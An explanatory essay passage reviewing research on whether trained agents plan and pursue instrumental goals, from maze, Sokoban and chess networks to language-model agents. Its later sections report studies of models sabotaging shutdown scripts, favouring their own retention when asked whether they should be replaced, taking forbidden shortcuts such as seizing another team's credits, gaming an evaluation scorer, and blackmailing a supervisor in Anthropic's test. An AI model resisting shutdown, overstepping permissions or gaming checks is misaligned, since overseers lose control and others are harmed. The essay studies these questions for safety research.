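Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more directly inside the maze agent that Turner and Krakovna disagreed about. The agent was trained with cheese near the top right corner, and its network has about 3.5 million parameters in 15 layers.

They tested it in about 5,200 new mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Each maze had a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. A simple statistical model using three distances could predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would do so. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to the decision square in a straight line.

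The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because a mouse can't walk through walls. Suppose the cheese is twenty steps away in two mazes, but in one it lies just behind the wall beside the mouse. A planner that discounts later rewards would value both equally. This agent seems more inclined to pursue the cheese that looks near, as if seeing it triggered the pursuit. The effect is fairly weak. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and the expected pattern appeared in nine of thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions.

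A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works roughly like a map of the maze. In eleven of them, the high numbers appear where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. So these channels affect behaviour mostly, though not entirely, through the cheese's location.

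They could also steer the mouse by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the region corresponding to that number. This worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top right corner. They measured the effect with a kind of average of the probabilities of each step on the way to the target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must track it too.

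Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. The channels encode a location that the agent's choices depend on, but a reflex such as "if cheese looks near, head toward it" also needs to register where the cheese is. Turning a thermostat's dial changes what it aims for, while warming its thermometer changes only what it registers, and both affect the heating. The edits to the agent could likewise have changed either its aim or what it registered. When the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the network's activations, the agent usually behaved as if they had hidden the cheese, while adding the difference didn't make it pursue the cheese more strongly. This looks more like a change in what the agent registered than in what it aimed for.

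The experiments count against the agent having a single goal stored in one place. The agent is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and which one prevails depends on the maze. This is close to what shard theory predicts, and to Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness. The agent also finds its way through mazes it has never seen, so it presumably computes routes to some extent. The experiments didn't test whether it does so by predicting the results of its moves.

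### Plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game without a built-in model of it. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

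The network has a grid-shaped memory that lines up with the board, and it updates this memory three times before each move. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers for predicting a fact from a network's activations. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto it, and from where. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

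A prediction about the agent's future moves may not be part of how it chooses them, so the researchers tried changing the plan. They built 200 levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's memory so that it marked the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never step on, and the start of the long route as the way to go. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which of the three layers they altered. Random alterations of similar size had this effect in about 30 percent of cases. Changing the route of a box was harder, succeeding in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random alterations.

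Extra time also improved the agent's plans. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the routes in its memory predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to solve more levels with extra time at about the point when these representations formed. A fixed mapping from images to actions would not benefit from more time with the same image. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In some examples, it formed a direct route for a box, then switched to a longer one when the direct route turned out to be impossible. It also revised its plans in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, which had never happened in training.

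Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how another network of this design plans. Of its 96 memory channels, 59 store paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

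The process begins with a few marks next to the boxes and the targets. Learned filters extend each mark one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, continuing straight where possible. Obstacles produce negative numbers. If a path runs into a wall, these spread back along the path and erase its last few squares, which leaves room for another path. Where two directions compete on the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

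In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but soon only one remained. When the researchers disabled the connections that let the directions suppress each other, both routes stayed. They also used their account to extend the network's abilities. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when they strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4.

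Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this is an optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, with a learned objective that differs from the reward. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers in the path channels don't fall as a path gets longer. The agent favors short paths only because they connect to the target sooner. The researchers exploited this to get the agent to take the longer of two paths.

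Part of the network's objective arguably lies in how the search runs, so the network may not meet the strict definition of Hubinger and colleagues, who require the objective to be explicitly represented. That matters less for instrumental convergence, because the network still encodes where the boxes should end up, works out how pushes would get them there, and acts on the result.

So reinforcement learning can produce planning in a network whose designers didn't build in a planner. It is less clear how often this happens. The network's grid-shaped memory and repeated updates suit Sokoban very well. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more conventional network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. These studies also don't establish that the CoinRun and maze agents, which pursued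 the wrong goal, do any planning. The Sokoban agent does plan, but its departure from its reward is harmless.

### Look-ahead and caution in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. The program explores possible continuations, using the network's output to prioritize moves. The network can also play well without external search by choosing its top move, with ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues trained a similar network on evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional engine, to play without external search.

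Such results don't prove that heuristics can replace planning, because a network without an external search program may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's network does. They used puzzles with one clearly best line of play. When the network chose its move, its activations already contained information about the player's following move, two turns of play later. Disrupting the activations for the square where that later move would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its present move.

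Leela's network resembles the imaginary robot that learned from recordings of a planner, because its training rewards it for matching the moves that the search program favoured in past games. It could have memorized many patterns without looking ahead, and it probably did memorize some, but it also learned a limited form of the look-ahead it was copying. This supports the earlier suggestion that it is hard for a network of realistic size to imitate a planner in varied situations by memorization alone.

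Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several, as search requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far and how much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

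Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then found that the network can compute the right move and still play a different one. They read off the move the network would play if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Close to half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present but somewhat weaker. A probe could read the later move from the activations with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solves.

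The late layers seem to override the solution in favor of safer moves. In 87 percent of these puzzles, the winning line gives up material, and the network mostly plays a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 puzzles it had missed but made it miss 129 it had solved, so favoring safer moves sometimes helps.

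As in CoinRun, the policy and the value estimate disagreed. Leela's network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one the network chose, so this time the value estimate was the better guide. The training objective does not explain the errors. The search program that had supplied the training targets, when run on these puzzles, devoted an average of 93 percent of its search to the correct move, so training would have favoured the solution if such positions had come up. Safe play presumably worked well in ordinary games, and the network carried it over to positions where it loses the win.

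Someone who had found only the network's look-ahead would have expected it to play these checkmates, so finding a network's planning circuit isn't enough to predict what it will do.

### Could they have protected themselves?

Most of these agents had no chance to show self-preservation or resource-seeking as a means to something else. Nobody could switch off the mouse in the maze, and it had nothing to gather on the way to the cheese. The CoinRun agent could die, and it did avoid monsters. But throughout training, dying had meant missing the coin, so a reflex explains this behavior as well as a calculation would. Stronger evidence of calculation would be if the agent avoided a new kind of danger that it could recognize only by working out the consequences. Other agents did have resources to seek, and hoarded keys and shields, but they seem to have hoarded them out of habit.

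The Sokoban network comes closer, because it plans and some of its moves permanently remove options. Keeping boxes out of corners preserves its ability to finish the level, much as an optimal policy in the power theorems avoids states it can't leave. But as far as researchers have traced them, its predictions concern boxes, walls and its own movements, not an off switch. The Utrecht essay made the same objection about chess programs.

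In chess, a safe king and extra pieces help with almost any plan for winning, much as survival and resources help with almost any goal. Leela's network contains both look-ahead and a learned preference for safety. They conflict in the overridden puzzles, where look-ahead favours giving up a piece to win and the preference for safety prevents it. If this is a small model of instrumental convergence, then the protective behaviour in these positions comes from the learned preference, and the planning works against it. The analogy is loose, because the king isn't the network and losing a game doesn't stop the network from running.

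A more direct test could start from the Sokoban network. The researchers could add a warden who walks toward a lever and ends the level on reaching it. In some training levels, the network would learn that it loses the reward when the warden reaches the lever, but no boxes would be within reach of the warden's path. In others, without a lever, it would learn that boxes block corridors. The researchers would then test it on a level where it could push a spare box into the warden's corridor. If it did so at the first opportunity, that would be hard to explain as a reinforced habit, especially if the researchers could read the plan from the path channels beforehand and stop the behaviour by erasing it. They would also need levels in which the warden's arrival doesn't affect the reward, because a network that blocked the corridor there too might only have learned to put boxes in front of wardens.

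## What language-model agents show

A language model predicts text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it issue commands, such as running a program or editing a file, and feeding the results back to it. Whoever runs the agent usually writes its goal into the prompt, the text it starts from, so anyone can read the goal there, whereas researchers had to search the maze agent's activations for its goals. The goal is like the destination in the route-finding app, which is there only while somebody is using the app.

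A language-model agent that interferes with its own shutdown may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off. If the prompt mentions replacement or deletion, the agent may instead be imitating human writing, in which characters who face such threats tend to fight back. Or it may be trying to follow instructions that tell it both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. The behaviour can look the same in all three cases, but only the first is what Bostrom described.

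### Sabotage during a maths test

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance after overwriting the script. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

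An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 percent in o3 and 0 percent in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt said that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction."

Adding one sentence to the prompt stopped o3 and GPT-5 from resisting shutdown, which would be unlikely if the models had a strong drive to survive. Palisade's researchers didn't claim to have found such a drive, and they attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task.

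### Ambiguous instructions

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for a simpler explanation. They rebuilt the experiment from Palisade's published transcripts and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shutdown warning arrived with the third problem, before the model had submitted any answers. They counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to run the shutdown command.

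| What the model was told | When shutdown came | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | Before it finished | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | Before it finished | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | Before it finished | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | Before it finished | 100% |
| The original, unclarified instructions | After it finished | 100% |

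In the other 93 percent of runs, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save them, or read the script rather than sabotage it. But in some runs where it had been told to comply, it tried to rename the file or remove the script's permission to run.

Whenever Gemini had been told to comply and didn't, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 percent of these runs, it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the online discussion, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that the game will end early if you take the key. Many players would assume that getting the key anyway was the puzzle.

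The clarified prompt gave shutdown precedence. It also told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing that this was how to comply. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore have come from correcting that misunderstanding. The prompt also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs. Palisade's own clarified prompts were less effective when the Google DeepMind team tried them, so small differences in wording evidently matter a good deal.

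The threat to wipe and replace the model made no difference, but the researchers tested it only together with the clarified instructions. Instructions that firm could override a weak preference for survival every time. The researchers accept that a mild preference remains possible, and they conclude that this environment is too noisy to measure one.

Thorstad uses these results against an empirical argument for catastrophic risk. The argument is that because some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, future systems will probably resist it when their actions would cause a catastrophe. He objects that nothing in Palisade's task could cause serious harm, that the evidence comes from one study of one task, that the resistance comes largely from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions remove it. The first two objections seem right. The third holds only when the models are told to comply,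 because without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. He also suggests that giving models the reason for the shutdown removed their resistance, but the clarified instructions had already removed it before the researchers mentioned replacement.

### Whose goal it is

Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post thought the results were better explained by a model that recognizes why staying on would help but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction. In reply, another participant distinguished *narrow* instrumental convergence, where a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from a *general* tendency to preserve itself, which training instils and which persists across tasks. He thought instruction-following and the narrow kind could explain everything in the experiment.

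The first commenter thought an agent could be dangerous without the general kind. If it concludes in every session that staying on is useful, it will resist shutdown every time, even if its goals change between sessions. The reply was that people could then control the agent through the prompt, by adding constraints that override the user's task.

A language model could show instrumental convergence with a goal that exists only in its prompt, provided it actually uses that goal to choose between predicted outcomes. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because of how shutdown would affect its games, and his argument doesn't require the robot to have had the same goal the day before.

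Constraints in the prompt may not be a reliable defence. The first commenter doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance, and the other participant agreed, since Gemini seemed unsure what the user intended. Someone else suggested giving the model its goal through further training instead of a prompt, and testing whether it resists shutdown without any conflicting instruction. Someone who replied predicted stronger resistance in that case.

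### Training on tasks and training on approval

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and the algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. They may also train models directly on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems. This second method is more like the training of the imaginary cleaning robots, because the reward depends on getting something done. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether it makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals than human feedback does. To find out, they wrote *InstrumentalEval*, a set of 76 scenarios in which a model could do things such as avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring.

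The comparison is difficult because scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short ending to each scenario. One version told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and preserve its ability to act, while the other forbade deception, shutdown resistance and similar behaviour. Another model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy. It judged that 82 percent of Qwen3-30B Instruct's responses did so with the first ending, compared with 3 percent with the second.

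Qwen3 also comes in a "Thinking" version, with more training in extended reasoning. If training on tasks encouraged instrumental strategies, this version might score higher than the Instruct version. With the encouraging ending, the smaller Thinking model did (82 percent against 72), but the larger one scored lower (73 against 82). With the forbidding ending, both Thinking models scored slightly higher, though the difference for the larger pair was about one scenario. These results show no clear pattern, and the versions differ in more than one respect.

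The untuned *base* models are more informative about imitation because they have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The two base models still gave instrumental responses in 60 and 66 percent of usable cases with the encouraging ending, and in about a quarter with the forbidding one. So a model can write a plan to avoid shutdown after learning only from text. But writing a plan is easier than carrying one out, and the scenarios come close to prompting for one.

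More training on human feedback can also strengthen models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. Ethan Perez and colleagues found this in 2023, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Their questionnaires measured what models write about shutdown, which may differ from what they do as agents.

### Arguing for one's own side

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is a poor test, because training may have taught it to deny this. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests for inconsistency instead. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company has to decide whether to replace its AI system with a candidate that scores slightly better on average. The model gives its recommendation twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The model's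 *self-preservation rate* is the proportion of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the deployed system when playing the deployed system, but replacing it when playing the candidate.

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast had the highest, at 78 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at 3.5 percent. When models were the deployed system, they often brought up switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

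This bias is real, but it probably has little to do with instrumental convergence. The scenarios don't give the model a task that it could finish only by staying in place. An agent planning for the company's benefit would give the same advice in both roles. A lawyer who argues for whoever hires her would score 100 percent without caring about her own survival. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral judge and found that models with high rates agreed with the judge much more when playing the candidate than when playing the deployed system. That suggests most of the distortion comes from the deployed role. But the candidate is better on average, so even an advocate that ignored the merits would often agree with a neutral judge when arguing for it. A useful extra control would have the model speak for an old database that a company was thinking of replacing.

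The effects of wording are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-30B Instruct had a rate of 81 percent when the prompt described the other system as a competitor and 68 percent when it described that system as a fine-tuned version of the model. The model is replaced in both cases, so the difference might come from the word "competitor". But an agent that cared about its goals might also prefer a fine-tuned successor, because such a successor would be more likely to share them.

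Longer reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 70 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 38 percent at its highest. If the models had to work out that survival was useful, one would expect longer reasoning to increase the bias. But reasoning may also help a model notice that it is being tested. Telling Qwen3-30B Thinking that this was an evaluation lowered its rate from 33 to 20 percent, while the Instruct version showed no such drop.

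A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement either. In another test with real product names and benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with worse scores.

### Forbidden shortcuts in office work

The more recent *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents in less dramatic, everyday work, using seven tasks with files, tools and written policies. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down, request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it has to submit an analysis before its virtual machine goes offline, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls. A program checks what the agent did, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of its reasoning.

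Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task, three times per version. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or about 5 percent. The table shows seven of the eight versions, each with 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the task is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical, and with existential framing | 3 |
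| Policy is vague | 14 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Permitted, but the shortcut doesn't help | 1 |
| Forbidden, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

With permission held fixed, agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so usefulness clearly matters. If the agents had been reacting only to the sight of an available shortcut, the two counts would have been closer. An agent that merely follows instructions could still behave this way, because it has no reason to use a permitted tool that doesn't help with its task.

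The blocked-route runs are a harder test of that explanation because the agent has to break a rule or leave the task unfinished. Agents broke the rule in 18 percent of these runs, so they usually follow the rules when the rules conflict with the task. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 scaled the service safely, came up 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reached the same point, reported the shortfall and stopped.

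Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 exceptions were shortcuts taken to complete the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the shortcut rate on blocked tasks fell from 13 in 18 to 4 in 18 when the researchers added either a policy reminder or an approved way to report the problem. They found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

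A much more serious incident also seems to have arisen from the agents' task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had spent days trying to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

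### Scattered errors

If agents do pursue objectives, their failures should show some consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a robot should stop on a mark. If it always stops 3 cm to the right, its squared error is 9, all from bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it stops 3 cm to the left half the time and 3 cm to the right otherwise, the average is on the mark and the incoherence is 1. If it stops 1 cm to the right half the time and 5 cm to the right otherwise, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 4, so the incoherence is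 4/(9 + 4), or about 31 percent.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the comparison was between a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. On one safety question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which makes it difficult to see a stable preference for survival in its answers.

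Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. From all their results, the researchers expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

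That forecast goes beyond the measurements. Most of the tasks have a correct answer, so the errors largely reflect how the model fails when a question is too hard. An agent can also vary its methods while pursuing one end. Gemini responded to the shutdown warning by saving files, submitting early or renaming the script, and most of these responses served to protect its work. They would look incoherent to someone scoring the choice of method, but not to someone scoring whether the work survived.

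Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a system could move from state to state optimize a fixed objective. Belrose and Pope's reply about addition applies to this counting argument. Hägele and colleagues' stronger argument is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

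### Chimps and desserts

In the 1970s, several psychologists believed they had taught apes to use sign language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and people took this as a new phrase. Herbert Terrace then systematically recorded his own chimp, Nim, whose longest sequence was sixteen signs begging for an orange. He found that trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

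*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming AI has repeated the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. It criticizes the use of anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretations. Even a study with a control condition may not support its conclusion. In one study, researchers instructed models either to underperform on dangerous questions or to answer them correctly, and the models did worse when told to underperform. This result is compatible with the models simply following instructions.

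Summerfield and colleagues make the same point about shutdown. If a model were told to recommend dessert A but also that dessert B is better, nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. A model told both to solve every problem and to shut itself down faces the same sort of conflict, and the result sounds threatening only because of the cover story. They propose running such harmless versions for comparison.

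A model that disables its shutdown script has removed a means of control, whereas recommending dessert B doesn't stop anyone from recommending A later. An agent that resolves conflicting instructions this way is a problem whatever the cause. But the dessert comparison still implies that, to attribute the behaviour to a goal, an experimenter would have to show that the model resolves conflicts over shutdown differently from equally balanced conflicts over something trivial.

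The criticism applies most clearly to Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The experiment's designers acknowledged that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model's behaviour in such a role reveals little about how it behaves otherwise. As with Gunter and colleagues' fictional characters, this is less comforting when the agent has access to real email.

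*Instrumental Choices* meets several of these demands by using matched controls and ordinary workplace settings. The low overall rate of such behaviour it reports also suggests that studies with more dramatic scenarios are a poor guide to how often the behaviour happens in normal use.

### Four cells

An experimenter could separate the explanations by independently varying whether staying on helps with the task and whether the prompt contains survival cues such as "you will be wiped and replaced". In every condition, the prompt would clearly tell the agent to allow the shutdown. The table shows what each kind of agent would do.

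| Kind of agent | Helps, no cues | Helps, cues | Doesn't help, no cues | Doesn't help, cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that cares only about the task | Resists | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Planner with a lasting goal of its own | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Cue-driven policy | Complies | Resists | Complies | Resists |
| Instruction-follower | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |

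The clear instruction is essential because, without it, the instruction-follower has been told only to finish. It then also resists whenever staying on helps, which makes it indistinguishable from the planner that cares only about the task. Even with the instruction, compliance in all four cells is the hardest result to interpret, because a planner would comply throughout if it ranked obedience above its task, or if it had a lasting goal but recognized the test and decided to wait.

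The Google DeepMind experiment comes close. With clear instructions, all three models complied in both conditions where staying on would have helped with the task. This rules out a planner that puts its task above everything else and a policy in which survival cues reliably trigger resistance. The models also complied when the shutdown came after the task, though that version kept the original instructions and had no survival cues. The experiment did not test a model that finishes its work and then learns that it will be wiped and replaced. The task could not explain resistance in that condition.

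Anthropic's experiments offer a hint about that cell. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post pointed out that the models in those experiments seemed to resist replacement even without being given a specific goal. A cue-driven policy would do this, but so would a planner with a lasting goal, and telling them apart requires running the same test without the cues. *Instrumental Choices* varies the shortcut's usefulness well, but it adds existential framing only where the shortcut is both useful and forbidden. The role-swapping study varies the cues, but staying in operation never helps with a task, and the study measures recommendations rather than actions. Because the studies use different models and measures, their results can't simply be combined into one table.

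Looking inside the models could help, but so far this work has addressed a different question. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* tests whether changing a small model's activations can move it from "keep" toward "stop" in artificial shutdown scenarios without affecting its answers on other tasks. The paper states explicitly that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. As with the cheese channels in the maze agent, an edit that changes the choice might alter what the model favours or only what it registers.

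The four cells also cannot rule out that training on tasks produced a habit of pressing on whenever something interrupts unfinished work, since this habit would give the same results as a planner that pursues only the task. To separate the two, the experimenter could change the facts while keeping the wording of the interruption the same. For example, the agent might read in an early file that another program will finish its work after the shutdown. A planner would then have no reason to resist, but the habit would still make the agent do so. In another version, the agent might read a notice that someone will clear a certain folder at noon, with no mention of shutdown, survival or an interrupted task, while a separate file shows that its own program runs from that folder. If the agent moved its program before noon when it had work left, but not when it had finished, that would be hard to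 explain unless it had worked out what the deletion would do.
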